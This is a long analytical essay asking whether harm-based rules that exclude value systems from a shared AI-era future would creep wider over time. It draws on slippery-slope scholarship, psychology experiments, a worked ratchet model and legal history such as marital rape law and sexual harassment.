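# Concept creep and harm-based rules for excluding values

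## What concept creep is, and what a harm-based exclusion rule would do

Concept creep is the gradual widening of harm-related concepts, such as abuse, bullying and trauma, to cover new kinds of cases and milder ones. The term comes from psychology. Haslam (2016), in *Concept Creep*, examined six concepts that psychologists use (abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice) and argued that their meanings had become much broader in recent years.

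Haslam distinguished two directions in which a concept can grow. In horizontal creep, it extends outward to a different kind of phenomenon. "Bullying" once meant something that happened between children at school, and people now also use it for the treatment of colleagues at work. In vertical creep, a concept extends downward to less extreme phenomena. For example, a single afternoon of cruelty counts as bullying once the definition no longer requires repeated aggression. A concept can creep horizontally while its threshold, the severity above which a case counts, stays the same, since an office bully may be as vicious as a schoolyard one.

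The definition of concept creep leaves open whether the widening is a mistake. Someone who learns that neglect can damage a child as badly as hitting does, and then starts calling neglect abuse, has widened the concept of abuse and may well be right.

The same words appear in rules, where their breadth affects who loses something. A harm-based exclusion rule denies a value system, group or person some standing or share because of the harm that people attribute to it. A value system here is a set of aims and moral beliefs that would shape how a person, group or AI uses resources. This report considers a hypothetical rule about which values may shape the long-term future, in a world that people run with advanced AI or that AI runs for them. If such a rule started out narrow, would it predictably expand to cover views that its drafters merely disliked?

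### Why anyone would exclude values from the future

People who write about dividing the future mostly start from bargaining, which favours including everyone. Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In his example, Victoria cares most about animal suffering and her friend Paul cares most about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian in return for Victoria giving 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, and both think the world is better for the deal. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies the idea on a much larger scale in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), one of its "Better Futures" essays. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small minority are total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing across everybody. If the majority takes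 the Milky Way and the minority takes every other reachable galaxy, both get a future close to the best they could imagine. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* similarly describes a society of a million people who each decide what to do with their own distant galaxy. A "share" here means the portion of resources used according to a particular value system.

However, bargains protect only the parties to them. A captive in someone else's galaxy is not a party, and gets help only if some bargainer cares enough to trade for it. Forethought expects that a minority who care about digital minds could bargain for their better treatment with an indifferent majority, provided that the majority would give up little in return. But Ord points out that offering payment can encourage the behavior it is meant to stop. For example, a vegetarian who sees nothing wrong with meat could take it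 up just to be paid for giving it up again.

The deliberate version of this is extortion, which Forethought treats as a serious threat to bargaining as a whole. For example, suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources for uses he thinks are worthless. On moral views that weigh bad things more heavily than good ones, the future could lose most of its value if people spend even a small fraction of resources carrying out such threats.

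Alice at least does not want the suffering for its own sake, and would drop it if the threat stopped working. Indifference may be harder to deal with. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would agree on wanting if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. He worried that perhaps only 20 percent of people would care about being nice, even after this improvement. The other 80 percent might vote to let anyone with computing power do anything with it, including "creating innocent sentients and torturing them". The rule would pass because only the 20 percent would see any downside to it.

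Some agents might want the atrocity itself. Yudkowsky gave an example in a note he added in 2023 to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of his proposal on the AI alignment website Arbital, and credited the point to Thomas Cederborg. In the example, if negotiations fail, a lottery makes one participant dictator. One percent of participants would use the position to create Hell for everybody else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If the other 99 percent all want the same Heaven, the failure of negotiations is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to each of them, slightly worse than nothing. They would do better to give the 1 percent the entire future in return for a promise of no Hell. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start negotiations with a random dictator as the fallback. That fixes the procedure but still lets the 1 percent take part,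 whereas an exclusion rule would keep them out.

### How precisely existing proposals word a limit

Despite this worry, explicit limits are rare. Ord's definition of moral trade doesn't exclude any moral view. He grants that moral trades aren't guaranteed to improve the world, since people outside a trade may judge that it made things worse. But he thinks such losses are very unlikely to outweigh the gains if people of all views take part.

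Forethought urges people to try hard to prevent value-destroying threats, even at some sacrifice. It doesn't spell out a limit on which values may hold a share, and it doubts whether a legal system that reliably prevented such threats would be stable and acceptable to all sides. A ban on threats would in any case be a rule about conduct, so Alice could keep her values and her galaxy as long as she stopped extorting Bob. The essay also raises the opposite concern, that a majority could ban things it doesn't especially value but a minority values highly. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* compares this to the criminalisation of MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a hedonist could arguably call a ban on the best goods that money can buy.

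Yudkowsky considered writing an exclusion into the AI's starting instructions but decided against it. He thought some wishes deserve no help even if humanity coherently has them. But an added clause adds chances of error, and it may rule out something that made more sense than its author thought. He wrote that if he dared to set down ten rights, he would get "at least three Wrong". He also objected on principle. He said that programmers who write in their own criteria of wisdom and kindness are taking over the world by proxy, and he checked the temptation by asking whether he would want al-Qaeda's programmers to do the same. He would let the builders shut the AI down but not direct it. He guessed that humanity, once extrapolated, would adopt its own bill of rights and might make it permanent.

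The Arbital page goes further and specifies a filter. The AI first works out what everyone on Earth would coherently want, then what the project's contributors would want. The second result can approve or reject the first but not edit it. After a rejection, the AI repeats the exercise for all of humanity but leaves out every decision process that, given unilateral power, "would not bother to extrapolate others' volitions or care about their welfare". The AI then checks the new result against the contributors' extrapolated wishes in the same way, and shuts down if it is rejected again. The page defends the filter on the grounds that anyone who thinks it acceptable to act unilaterally has no basis for complaint when others unilaterally leave them out.

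This is the most exact wording in any of these works, but it is not quite a harm-based rule. It tests a disposition, how a mind would behave with nobody to check it. It sets no threshold of severity and does not mention suffering. It can remove part of a person's extrapolated outlook while keeping the rest. It still depends on the word "others", whose meaning could expand. In the page's worrying scenario, 90 percent of humanity is content to own and hurt artificial people while respecting one another's rights. That majority might pass the filter unless "others" includes the artificial people.

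### A sample rule and five cases

Since nobody has supplied a harm-based rule to examine, an invented one has to do:

> No share goes to a value system whose realization requires inflicting severe suffering on beings who do not consent.

We can call this the sample rule and suppose that its drafters had torturers in mind. The table lists five value systems in order of their distance from that case. For each, it gives the word in the rule whose meaning must be broadened most for the rule to apply.

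| Case | Word that stretches | Reading needed to cover the case |
|---|---|---|
| Torture of captives | None | The ordinary one |
| Farming that makes animals suffer | "beings" | Any creature that can feel, and not only persons |
| Harsh beating of children as a religious duty | "severe" | Painful and frightening, though well short of torture |
| Shunning of people who leave a community | "inflicting" | Withdrawing company and affection, as well as doing something to a person |
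| A creed that others find demeaning | "suffering" | Feeling degraded by what other people believe |

The order reflects what the drafters had in mind, not moral seriousness. Someone who holds that a hen's pain counts as much as a prisoner's will say that animal farming always belonged at the core and that the drafters failed to notice. Extending "beings" to animals is horizontal creep, which can happen without lowering the threshold for "severe". Lowering that threshold from torture to beatings is vertical creep.

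The words "requires" and "consent" also matter in several of the cases. People who want to eat meat do not need animals to suffer if a factory can grow the same meat from cells, so their value system keeps its share if "requires" is read strictly, but loses it if an official takes the word to mean "usually involves". A small child cannot consent to being beaten, and a parent who claims to consent on the child's behalf is also the person doing the beating. An adult who joined a community knowing that it shuns people who leave has arguably consented to being shunned. Forethought points out that people could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy their servitude, which might still be bad. The sample rule would not protect such minds, because they consent to everything.

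When the rule is extended to cover a demeaning creed, nearly every word in it has been stretched beyond its original meaning. The creed now counts as harmful if people believe it and others know this and mind, even if the believers do nothing to anyone. This extension also ignores the harm-offence distinction, which separates setting back a person's interests from upsetting them. Many people would want a rule of this kind to respect that distinction.

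### Five ways a rule can widen

Suppose nobody thinks the sample rule covers shunning when the drafters finish it, but fifty years later a community loses its share for shunning people who leave. This could happen in at least five different ways.

The word may have changed its meaning. People have generally come to speak of ostracism as something a group inflicts, and they read the old text that way. This is concept creep in the strict sense. Or the word may mean what it always did, but the judge's threshold has dropped, so a degree of loneliness that once fell short of "severe" now counts as severe. Either change can happen without anyone deciding to make it.

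The remaining routes involve an identifiable decision. Legislators, or others with the power to amend the text, may add the words "or prolonged isolation". A court may leave the text alone but hold that cutting a person off from everyone they know is relevantly similar to solitary confinement, and later courts then follow that precedent. Or officials may enforce the rule selectively, using a strained reading to bring a case against one unpopular sect while never investigating a respectable church that treats its former members the same way.

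The differences among the five routes affect what counts as evidence and which safeguards work. A study showing that people use "harm" more broadly than their grandparents did is evidence that the word's meaning has changed, but a court that reads the text as its drafters understood it could ignore that change. We can learn something about politics from a legislature's repeated amendments to a statute, but perhaps very little about how people classify cases. A tight definition might limit drift in meaning, but it would not stop a legislature that is free to rewrite the definition. If AI systems enforced the rule for a very long time, the relative importance of the five routes could change again.

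The claim that a rule grows is also weaker than the claim that it grows to cover what its drafters disliked. Suppose the drafters of the sample rule eat meat, and the rule expands until it covers animal farming. The drafters would be the first to lose by this growth, so it would count against the stronger claim. A lopsided pattern would support the stronger claim. Two communities might be equally harsh in shunning people who leave, yet only the disliked community loses its share, or the rule might stop expanding at the point where it would begin to disadvantage the people in charge of it.

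Drafters die or lose office, and after fifty years the people who read and enforce the rule may detest things its drafters loved. Even if the drafters are confident that they would never abuse the rule, later enforcers might use it to exclude the drafters' own creed.

One view is that harm-based exclusion rules will broaden over time, because strong pressures widen them and little counteracts those pressures. Another is that most of this broadening will be moral learning, as people recognise real harms they had overlooked. A third is that these rules have no general tendency to broaden or narrow, and that how far one broadens depends on its wording and on the institutions that interpret, amend and enforce it.

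## The view that narrow exclusion rules will grow

The people who write a rule are seldom the people who apply it fifty years later. Schauer, a legal scholar who specialised in free speech, traced the fear of slippery slopes to this fact in his article *Slippery Slopes* (1985). In his terms, a slippery slope argument claims that permitting the instant case, which is up for decision now, will lead to the danger case, a later decision that the speaker fears, or at least make it more likely. There is often a good distinction between the two cases, but the official who handles the danger case did not draw it and may not understand it or want to keep it. The drafters of the sample rule know that they mean torture by "severe suffering", but their successors have only the word "severe" to guide them.

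Schauer wrote mainly about judges, and he thought that a slippery slope requires either imprecise language or limited understanding. Volokh's *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) defines slopes more broadly, as any case where decision A, which you might like, materially raises the probability that other people will make decision B, which you oppose. Under this definition, legislators and voters can move from A to B as well as judges, even if everyone can see a clear line between the two. Volokh conceded that slopes would be unlikely if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time for politics and always preferred the option closest to their favourite. A policy that is unpopular today would then stay unpopular tomorrow, whatever happened in between. He argued that many slopes arise because real politics doesn't meet these conditions.

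### How excluding torturers could lead to excluding others

One decision can make the next one cheaper. Volokh gives the example of a vote on street cameras. Suppose 20 percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want basic cameras whose tapes the police soon erase, and 60 percent want face recognition and permanent archives. Suppose also that 30 percent of the people in the second and third groups object to the expense. Basic cameras then win with 56 percent (14 + 42), whereas the full system would get only 42 percent if it came up first. Once the cameras are installed, the expense no longer puts people off, and 60 percent vote for the upgrade even though nobody has changed their mind about privacy.

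Enforcing the sample rule would also take expensive equipment and staff to monitor distant galaxies, and a tribunal would have to learn how to tell whether a value system requires suffering or merely tolerates it. Voters might pay for this to stop torture but not to stop shunning. Once inspectors were visiting every settlement, though, they could report on shunning at little extra cost. Their legal powers would also carry over. Volokh points out that a gun register could give police probable cause to search gun owners' homes if the legislature later banned guns. A right to enter settlements to look for torture chambers could similarly help inspectors enforce a later ban on shunning.

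A rule can also change what people believe. Volokh calls this the is-ought heuristic. People who have no time to study a question take the existence of a law as evidence that its assumptions are right. He cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43 to 57 percent when interviewers told respondents that Congress had enacted them. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a part of his article republished on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, adds that the effect depends on what people think justifies the law. The drafters of a rule that excludes torturers may have considered torture extreme enough to outweigh the usual reasons for bargaining with everybody. A generation later, people may think the rule rests on the simpler idea that values which hurt people deserve no share, and that idea also covers beatings and shunning.

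Judges can make the same inference. Volokh reports that some American courts took statutes against job discrimination as evidence of a general policy, and went on to prohibit discrimination by small employers whom the statutes had exempted. So an exemption for shunning in the sample rule might not protect communities that shun. Volokh expects attitudes to shift most where people lack firm views, trust the legal system and regard the question as complex. Whether a digital mind in another galaxy suffers severely is a very complex question. But many people already have firm views on whether parents may beat their children, and a community that considers such beatings a duty is very unlikely to defer to a statute.

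Small steps attract little opposition, because people are busy and anyone who fights a trivial change looks like an extremist. Haslam's history of the word "bullying", which Haidt (2016) condensed in *The Most Dangerous Creep On Campus*, illustrates how such steps add up. Researchers stopped requiring repetition and loosened the requirement that the bully have more power than the victim, and workplace researchers often dropped the requirement of intent. Broader definitions then entered state anti-bullying statutes. Amendments to the sample rule could likewise replace "severe" with "serious", and later "inflicting" with "knowingly allowing", without any single change seeming worth a fight. However, people might tolerate small narrowing steps just as easily, so this mechanism helps explain how a rule could change a lot, but not why it would become broader.

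Political momentum favours further exclusions, at least for a while. A campaign that has just won looks strong, so legislators, donors and activists join it. The organisation that got torturers excluded would still have its staff and mailing list, and would probably look for another cause. But Volokh notes that a defeat can also energise the losers, as gun registration might energise gun-rights groups.

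He treats changes in political power as a separate mechanism, and it may matter more here. If people who lose their share also lose their vote, each exclusion removes some of the people most likely to resist the next one. Suppose 46 people in a population of 100 want to exclude communities that beat their children, so the proposal fails. The majority then excludes 10 people for torture, all of whom would have opposed that proposal. Now 46 of the remaining 90 are in favour, which is 51 percent, and the proposal passes.

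None of this makes it inevitable that a narrow rule will grow. Volokh himself found only the cost-related mechanisms, financial and legal, fairly plausible in the case of gun registration. The difficulty of administering a rule can even lead to fewer restrictions. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, he recalls that the US Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity was so hard to administer. A tribunal that couldn't work out what "requires" means might similarly abandon the sample rule.

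Cases in which a broader rule followed a narrow one are easy to find but hard to interpret. In 1993 a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, denied that restricting cigarette machines was a slippery slope toward a total ban on smoking in public places. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments* pairs her remark with a report that the same commission had banned smoking in all public accommodations, including restaurants and taverns. The first measure may have helped cause the second, or growing hostility to smoking may have caused both. Volokh avoided relying on case studies for this reason.

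### How placing one case moves the next

Unlike legal history, experiments can isolate a cause. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, argued that many slippery slopes have an objective basis in how people categorize things. When people put a borderline case into a category, its boundary moves and the next case becomes easier to include.

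*The Slippery Slope Argument* (2006) reported a first test of this. Sixty psychology students at Cardiff University read about an imaginary Finnish scheme that protects land with an unusually high number of large animal species. Places with 114 and 149 species had failed to qualify, and places with 224 and 259 had qualified. Thirty of the students decided whether to protect a place with 179 species. Fifteen of them first learned that a place with 218 species had qualified, and none of them wanted to protect the new place. The other 15 first learned that a place with 194 species had qualified, and 11 of them wanted to protect it.

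The results fit a rule in which students put the boundary halfway between the highest failure and the lowest success. That boundary is 183.5 in the first group and 171.5 in the second, so the place with 179 species falls just below the first and just above the second.

The remaining 30 students rated a slippery slope argument built from the same numbers. In it, a housing association that wanted land to build on warned that protecting the first place would lead to protecting the place with 179 species. Students found the warning more convincing when the first place had 194 species (average rating 4.0) than when it had 218 (2.6). They seem to have expected the shift that the other students showed.

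The effect also appears when the same people judge the same case twice. In one of two further experiments described in Corner's *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation* (2008), 40 students judged the place with 179 species first after seeing the 218-species case and again after the 194-species case. Only a minority wanted to protect it the first time, but half did the second time.

The other experiment used crimes, so it is closer to an exclusion rule. Fifty-two students read about an island that punishes some crimes with less than 20 years in prison and others with 20 years or more. Some students learned that assault with a knife had been placed in the lower band, while others learned that assault without a weapon had. They then rated, from 0 to 10, whether assault with a gun belonged in the lower band too. The average rating was 5.18 among students who had read about the knife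 assault and 3.8 among those who had read about the unarmed assault.

These are small studies of students judging invented cases with nothing at stake, and each tests only one or two steps rather than a long series. They do show that a decision about one case can change the decision about the next. But in the last experiment the lenient category expanded, so the effect does not inherently lead to harsher judgments. If a tribunal ruled that a harsh beating was not "severe suffering", the ruling might keep the category from growing or even narrow it. The sample rule would grow in this way only if borderline cases were judged to fall inside the category more often than outside it.

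### Who gains from a broad rule

Incentives could produce that imbalance. Stuntz (2001), in *The Pathological Politics of Criminal Law*, argued that the main role of American criminal law is to empower prosecutors, whom he called the system's "real lawmakers". Legislators want to show voters that they are punishing crime. A broad offence helps them do this with little political risk, because they can rely on prosecutors not to charge everyone it covers. Prosecutors gain because broad offences are easier to prove, and because overlapping offences let them obtain guilty pleas by threatening a much heavier total sentence. Narrower laws would mostly benefit future defendants, who are unpopular and often do not know they will be defendants.

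There is therefore constant pressure to weaken or remove the elements of an offence that protect the accused. If prosecutors struggle to prove tangible harm when they charge political misconduct as fraud, for example, legislators can drop that requirement. The word "severe" in the sample rule is a similar obstacle. An enforcement office that kept losing cases over it would have good reason to ask for a weaker word, and legislators would have little to gain by refusing, since they could appear lenient toward torturers.

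Stuntz's argument is also relevant to the stronger claim that a rule will grow to cover whatever its makers dislike. A broad offence lets enforcers choose whom to target, which makes selective enforcement easy.

In one respect, the incentive to widen exclusion rules would be greater than the incentive to widen criminal law. Taxpayers pay for prisons, but excluding a value system frees its share for everybody else. If 100 groups have equal shares and the others expel one, each remaining group's share grows by about 1 percent. On the other hand, the targets of an exclusion rule would be richer than most criminal defendants. A group that controls a galaxy can hire advocates, form alliances and bargain. Stuntz was explaining a particular combination of electoral politics and largely unchecked local prosecutors (*Bill Stuntz and the Pathological Politics of Crime Control*, 2011), and a system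 without either might behave differently.

### A worked ratchet

A simple calculation shows how much these pressures could matter. Suppose that officials place the threshold for "severe" at 90 on a 100-point scale and review it at regular intervals. Each review lowers the threshold by 2 points with probability 0.3, raises it by 2 points with probability 0.1, and otherwise leaves it alone. The expected change per review is

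0.3 × (−2) + 0.1 × (+2) = −0.4 points.

After 50 reviews, the threshold is expected to fall by 50 × 0.4 = 20 points, to 70. If torture scores 95, a harsh beating 75 and shunning 50, the rule now covers beatings but still not shunning.

The table compares this with two other pairs of probabilities. The last column gives the standard deviation, which measures how much individual histories typically differ from the average.

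| Chance of lowering | Chance of raising | Expected change per review | Expected threshold after 50 reviews | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.40 | 70 | 8.5 |
| 0.22 | 0.18 | −0.08 | 86 | 8.9 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 90 | 8.9 |

If each review is as likely to raise the threshold as to lower it, there is no expected drift, however many reviews take place. The threshold has roughly a one in six chance of ending at least 10 points lower, but a rise of that size is equally likely. (If the threshold cannot go above 100, it falls by about one point on average.) So the argument depends on reviews being more likely to lower the threshold than to raise it, and frequent review and vague wording are not enough without that difference.

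A small asymmetry could still matter over a very long time. With probabilities of 0.22 and 0.18, the expected fall is only 4 points after 50 reviews, but it would be 40 points after 500 if the probabilities stayed the same.

### Is the argument a fallacy?

Critical thinking textbooks usually list the slippery slope as a fallacy, and the standard objection is that the speaker must show that each step is likely. This test is demanding because every step must happen. If five steps each have an 80 percent chance, the chance that all five happen is only 33 percent.

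Corner and colleagues reply that slope arguments are usually about what to do, so how bad the outcome is matters as well as how likely it is. A person can reasonably avoid a small risk of a disaster. In Corner and colleagues' study, 60 students rated arguments on topics such as identity cards and voluntary euthanasia. The students gave higher ratings when the text described a probable route to the bad outcome, and also when the outcome was worse. Rizzo and Whitman's *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* likewise requires one step to make the next more likely, but not necessarily highly likely.

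This reply supports caution, but not a prediction that the rule will grow. A 10 percent chance that the sample rule would grow to cover unpopular creeds might justify its drafters in abandoning it, even though it probably wouldn't grow that far. But Volokh points out that people who favour a narrow measure may vote it down because they fear a broader one, and everyone then loses something that most of them wanted, in this case protection for the captives. Schauer raised the further possibility that a slope is slippery on both sides, and here a society that refuses to exclude torturers might become used to torture.

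The ratchet is a better answer to the objection because it doesn't require any particular step to be likely. If each of 50 reviews has a 0.3 probability of lowering the threshold and a 0.1 probability of raising it, most reviews won't lower it, but the threshold still ends up below 90 in about 99 percent of histories. People who hold this view can therefore admit that they don't know which amendment or ruling will come next.

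Proponents of this view have to prove that widening is more likely than narrowing across many occasions, and that this remains true as the rule grows. The second claim may be harder to prove, because lowering the threshold from 90 to 50 extends the threat from torturers to ordinary religious communities, which have many members and friends. If their resistance made raising the threshold as likely as lowering it, the expected drift would stop there. One narrowing can also lead to another. Vermont repealed a law against oral sex in 1977, and later prohibited discrimination based on sexual orientation and opened adoption to same-sex couples. In *Baker v. State*, as Volokh recounts, the state's supreme court cited these changes when it required that same-sex couples receive the benefits of marriage.

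Psychological findings could support the asymmetry, for instance if people start counting milder cases as harmful once clear ones become rare. So could laws that legislators and courts have repeatedly widened. Harm-based categories that stayed narrow for a long time under similar pressures would be evidence against it. Proponents of the stronger claim must also show that the rules expand mainly to cover views their makers dislike.

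## The view that widening is mostly moral learning

In the worked example of the ratchet, the drop in the threshold for "severe" from 90 to 70 is a failure only if 90 was the right place to start. If a harsh beating damages a child as badly as some tortures damage an adult, the first officials set the threshold too high and their successors slowly corrected it.

People who hold the moral learning view think most widening of harm concepts has been correction of this kind. McGrath and Haslam (2020), in *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, describe it as one of two rival explanations for why Western societies pay more attention to harm than they used to. In this explanation, people are noticing harms they once ignored or tolerated, while in the other they are becoming over-sensitive and fragile. Under either explanation, words like "abuse" would cover more over time,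 so counting how people use the words can't settle which is right. The answer depends on whether the newly covered cases were harmful all along.

### What a missing word can cost

In the 1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because of a professor's unwanted sexual advances. When she applied for unemployment insurance, she had no name for what had happened, so she said she had quit for "personal reasons", and the state turned her down. Activists who were planning a public meeting about such experiences then chose the term "sexual harassment".

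The philosopher Miranda Fricker made Wood's story a central example in her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). She calls the problem hermeneutical injustice, which occurs when a person cannot make an important part of her experience intelligible because her society has no shared concept for it. Fricker thinks such gaps come from unequal power. Women had little part in law, politics, journalism and other professions that shape shared concepts, so those concepts fitted men's experience better.

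If Fricker is right, a narrow concept of harm already reflects who had a say in settling its meaning, so later generations who widen it aren't drifting from a neutral starting point. The sample rule's drafters would have words for the cruelties that they or people like them had suffered, and perhaps none for what happens to a digital mind.

Several psychologists made related points in 2016 commentaries on Haslam's original article. In *Justice and the Moral Lexicon*, Niemi and Young (2016) argued that wider concepts let mistreated groups gain recognition, and that Haslam worried more about people wrongly accused of bullying than about possible victims. They also noticed that Haslam himself relied on a wide concept of harm. He warned that calling angry arguments "abuse" trivialises what physically and sexually abused children go through, and trivialising suffering is not a prototypical injury.

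Cikara (2016), in *Concept Expansion as a Source of Empowerment*, challenged Haslam's suggestion that broad concepts encourage people to see themselves as helpless victims. She thought a label could have the opposite effect. Someone who can't tell whether a remark was prejudiced feels anxious and tends to avoid the people involved. Once she can call it prejudice, she may become angry instead, and anger motivates people to act together. A label can also alert well-meaning bystanders and open official channels. For example, insurers may pay for treatment once a mild condition counts as a disorder. Harper, Purser and Baguley, in *Do Concepts Creep to the Left and the Right*, attribute a similar argument to Cascardi and Brown's commentary, that broader diagnoses help people get treatment when they might otherwise have suffered alone.

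Haslam accepts much of this. He told McBain (2022), in *How “trauma” became a front in the culture war*, that sensitive definitions identify distress and misbehavior that people had previously tolerated, and that this is a good thing. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes a study in which Asian Americans tended to have narrower concepts of mental disorder than White Americans, which partly accounted for their less favorable attitudes to seeking help for mental health problems.

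The evidence for these benefits is mostly indirect. Cikara draws on research about uncertainty, anger and relations between groups, but she doesn't describe any experiment that compared people given a broader concept of prejudice with others. Haslam and colleagues describe such an experiment on trauma, by Jones and McNally, and its result points the other way. People led to adopt a broader concept of trauma were more likely to report lasting effects after watching a disturbing video.

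Even solid evidence that wider concepts bring benefits would not show that widening is moral learning, because a concept can be useful without being accurate. A broad definition of disorder might get people treatment that helps them even though nothing was wrong with them. Better evidence for moral learning comes from historical cases in which almost everyone now agrees that a harm existed before the law or the professions acknowledged it.

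### Would a ban on widening have blocked past advances?

Defenders of wider concepts often point out that people have made the same complaints before. Niemi and Young quote the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who objected in 1993 to the growing attention to child abuse and date rape. By the new standards, he wrote, the real deviants were "Not Bonnie and Clyde but Ozzie and Harriet", the wholesome parents of an American television comedy. Defenders argue that if such objections had prevailed, they would have blocked reforms that hardly anyone would now undo.

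One way to test this is to imagine a strict ban on widening. Nobody could apply a harm word to cases that were milder than, or different in kind from, those people accepted when they adopted the rule. Whether the ban would have blocked a reform depends on what the reform changed.

In 1962 the paediatrician C. Henry Kempe and four colleagues published *The Battered-Child Syndrome*. They had surveyed American hospitals, and 71 of them reported 302 cases in one year. Thirty-three of the children had died and 85 had permanent brain damage. Some children's X-rays showed several fractures at different stages of healing, which the parents' accounts of a fall could not explain. Kempe and his colleagues noted that doctors were reluctant to believe that parents had done this. When states began to require doctors to report suspected cases, some doctors objected that reporting would breach confidentiality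 and that parents would stop bringing injured children to hospital. By 1967 every state had a reporting law.

Kempe's discovery did not require anyone to revise the concept of cruelty. People in 1950 would have agreed that breaking a baby's arm was terrible, but they were wrong about how often parents did it. Because the discovery neither lowered a threshold nor added a new kind of harm, the strict ban would have allowed it.

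Sexual harassment is harder to classify. US law has prohibited employers from discriminating because of sex since 1964, but early plaintiffs who sued over harassment often lost. In 1975 a federal judge in Arizona dismissed a case in which two women said that their supervisor's advances had driven them from their jobs. He feared that every advance by one employee to another could lead to a lawsuit, and said that an employer could be safe from such suits only if its employees were asexual. In *Sexual Harassment of Working Women* (1979), the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that harassment was sex discrimination because it made women's jobs worse on account of their sex. In *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* (1986), the bank argued that Congress was concerned with tangible economic losses, not the psychological side of working life. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that a hostile working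 environment could break the law even without loss of pay.

On the bank's reading, the Court added a new kind of harm and the strict ban would have blocked the decision, while on MacKinnon's, the rule had covered that harm since 1964. They disagree about how generally to describe what the rule originally covered, and a ban on widening can't settle that. The Court did require harassment to be severe or pervasive enough to alter a person's working conditions, which answers the judge's fear of endless lawsuits, because a single clumsy invitation would very rarely qualify.

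Maitra (2018), in *New Words for Old Wrongs*, argues that labels such as "sexual harassment" and "statutory rape" help people see an experience as a new instance of a wrong they already recognise, but also distort how people understand it. The sample rule carries a similar risk. If a tribunal described shunning as "inflicting severe suffering", people would probably apply much of what they believe about torture to it.

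England and Wales added a new kind of harm to the criminal law in 2015, when section 76 of the Serious Crime Act made controlling or coercive conduct within an intimate or family relationship an offence. It can cover a man who takes his partner's wages, tracks her phone and forbids her to see her sister, even if he never hits her. Sceptics said that such conduct would be hard to prove, and that the police would do better to enforce the existing laws on assault and harassment. The offence requires repeated or continuous conduct that makes the victim fear violence on at least two occasions or causes her alarm or distress that substantially affects her daily life.

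The strict ban would have blocked this offence if the word in question had been "violence" or "assault". But the idea behind the offence shows that a concept can become broader in one respect and narrower in another. According to Kunnen's *Not All Violence in Relationships is 'Domestic Violence'* (2021), activists and feminist legal academics use "domestic violence" for a pattern of acts, physical or not, by which one partner seeks power and control over the other. In ordinary use the term has come to mean a single act of physical violence. The activists' concept covers a pattern of control by a man who never hits his partner, but not a single slap outside any such pattern.

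### Removing an exemption

The fourth reform is the criminalisation of marital rape. For centuries, English law held that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife. The judge Matthew Hale, whose treatise appeared in 1736, reasoned that a wife had permanently consented by marrying. In *R v R* (1991), a man had forced his way into the house where his wife was staying after she left him, and tried to have sex with her against her will. The statute defined rape as "unlawful" intercourse with a woman who did not consent, and his lawyers argued that "unlawful" meant outside marriage. The House of Lords, then the highest court, decided that the word added nothing and that Hale's theory was no longer part of the law.

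Some respected lawyers had opposed the change. In 1984 most members of the committee that advised the government on criminal law thought that a husband's rape of his wife lacked the special gravity of other rapes if the couple were living together, and that prosecutions might end marriages that could have recovered. Glanville Williams, perhaps the leading English scholar of criminal law, wrote in 1991 that the stigma of rape was too great a punishment for such husbands. In effect, he was objecting to vertical creep, because he thought the law was about to extend the word "rape" to a less serious wrong.

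He misunderstood the change. The court ended the exception for husbands. Rape already meant intercourse without consent, and the court did not reduce the force or injury the offence required. The strict ban would have allowed this, because the new cases were no milder than the old ones and differed only in who the offender was.

The same distinction applies to the sample rule. Suppose its drafters had added "except for the customary practices of established religions", and one such religion tortured captives as a penance. Deleting the exception would take away that religion's share, but the threshold would not change and harsh parents would be no closer to exclusion. Removing exemptions can expand a rule only as far as its original criterion reaches, whereas repeatedly lowering a threshold has no such limit. A rule can therefore cover more groups than it did fifty years ago without having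 crept.

Some exemptions deserve to stay, though. Legislators sometimes grant them as part of a bargain or because enforcement would cost too much, so the small American employers in Volokh's example may have had a fair complaint about losing theirs. Hale's exemption rested only on the fiction of permanent consent. It also matters whether judges or legislators make the change. The husband in *R v R* complained to the European Court of Human Rights that judges had made him a criminal after the event. The court rejected his complaint in 1995, partly because he could have foreseen where the law was heading.

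The strict ban would have allowed two of the four reforms and blocked one. Whether it would have blocked the fourth, the *Meritor* decision, depends on how one reads the original law. None of the four mainly lowered a threshold, so a critic who objects only to vertical creep could have supported them all. Sweden's 1979 ban on smacking children is a clearer example of a lowered threshold, and people in many countries still argue about whether to copy it.

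### Widenings that people later reversed

People remember these four reforms as advances because they succeeded. A fair count would also include the widenings that later generations rejected.

The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in the first edition of its diagnostic manual, in 1952. Many psychiatrists considered this more humane than treating it as a sin or a crime. In the extracts that Haidt selected, Haslam describes other conduct that people had regarded as a moral failing and later came to classify as a mental disorder. Evidence against the classification of homosexuality appeared in 1957, when the psychologist Evelyn Hooker reported that experts could not tell 30 gay men from 30 heterosexual men by their personality test results. The association dropped the diagnosis in 1973, after the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer argued that a disorder must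 regularly cause distress or impair a person's ability to function. Many gay people were content and functioned well.

This reversal was also moral learning, but it narrowed the concept. It resulted from a demand for evidence of harm, which suggests that a harm criterion can narrow a category as well as widen it.

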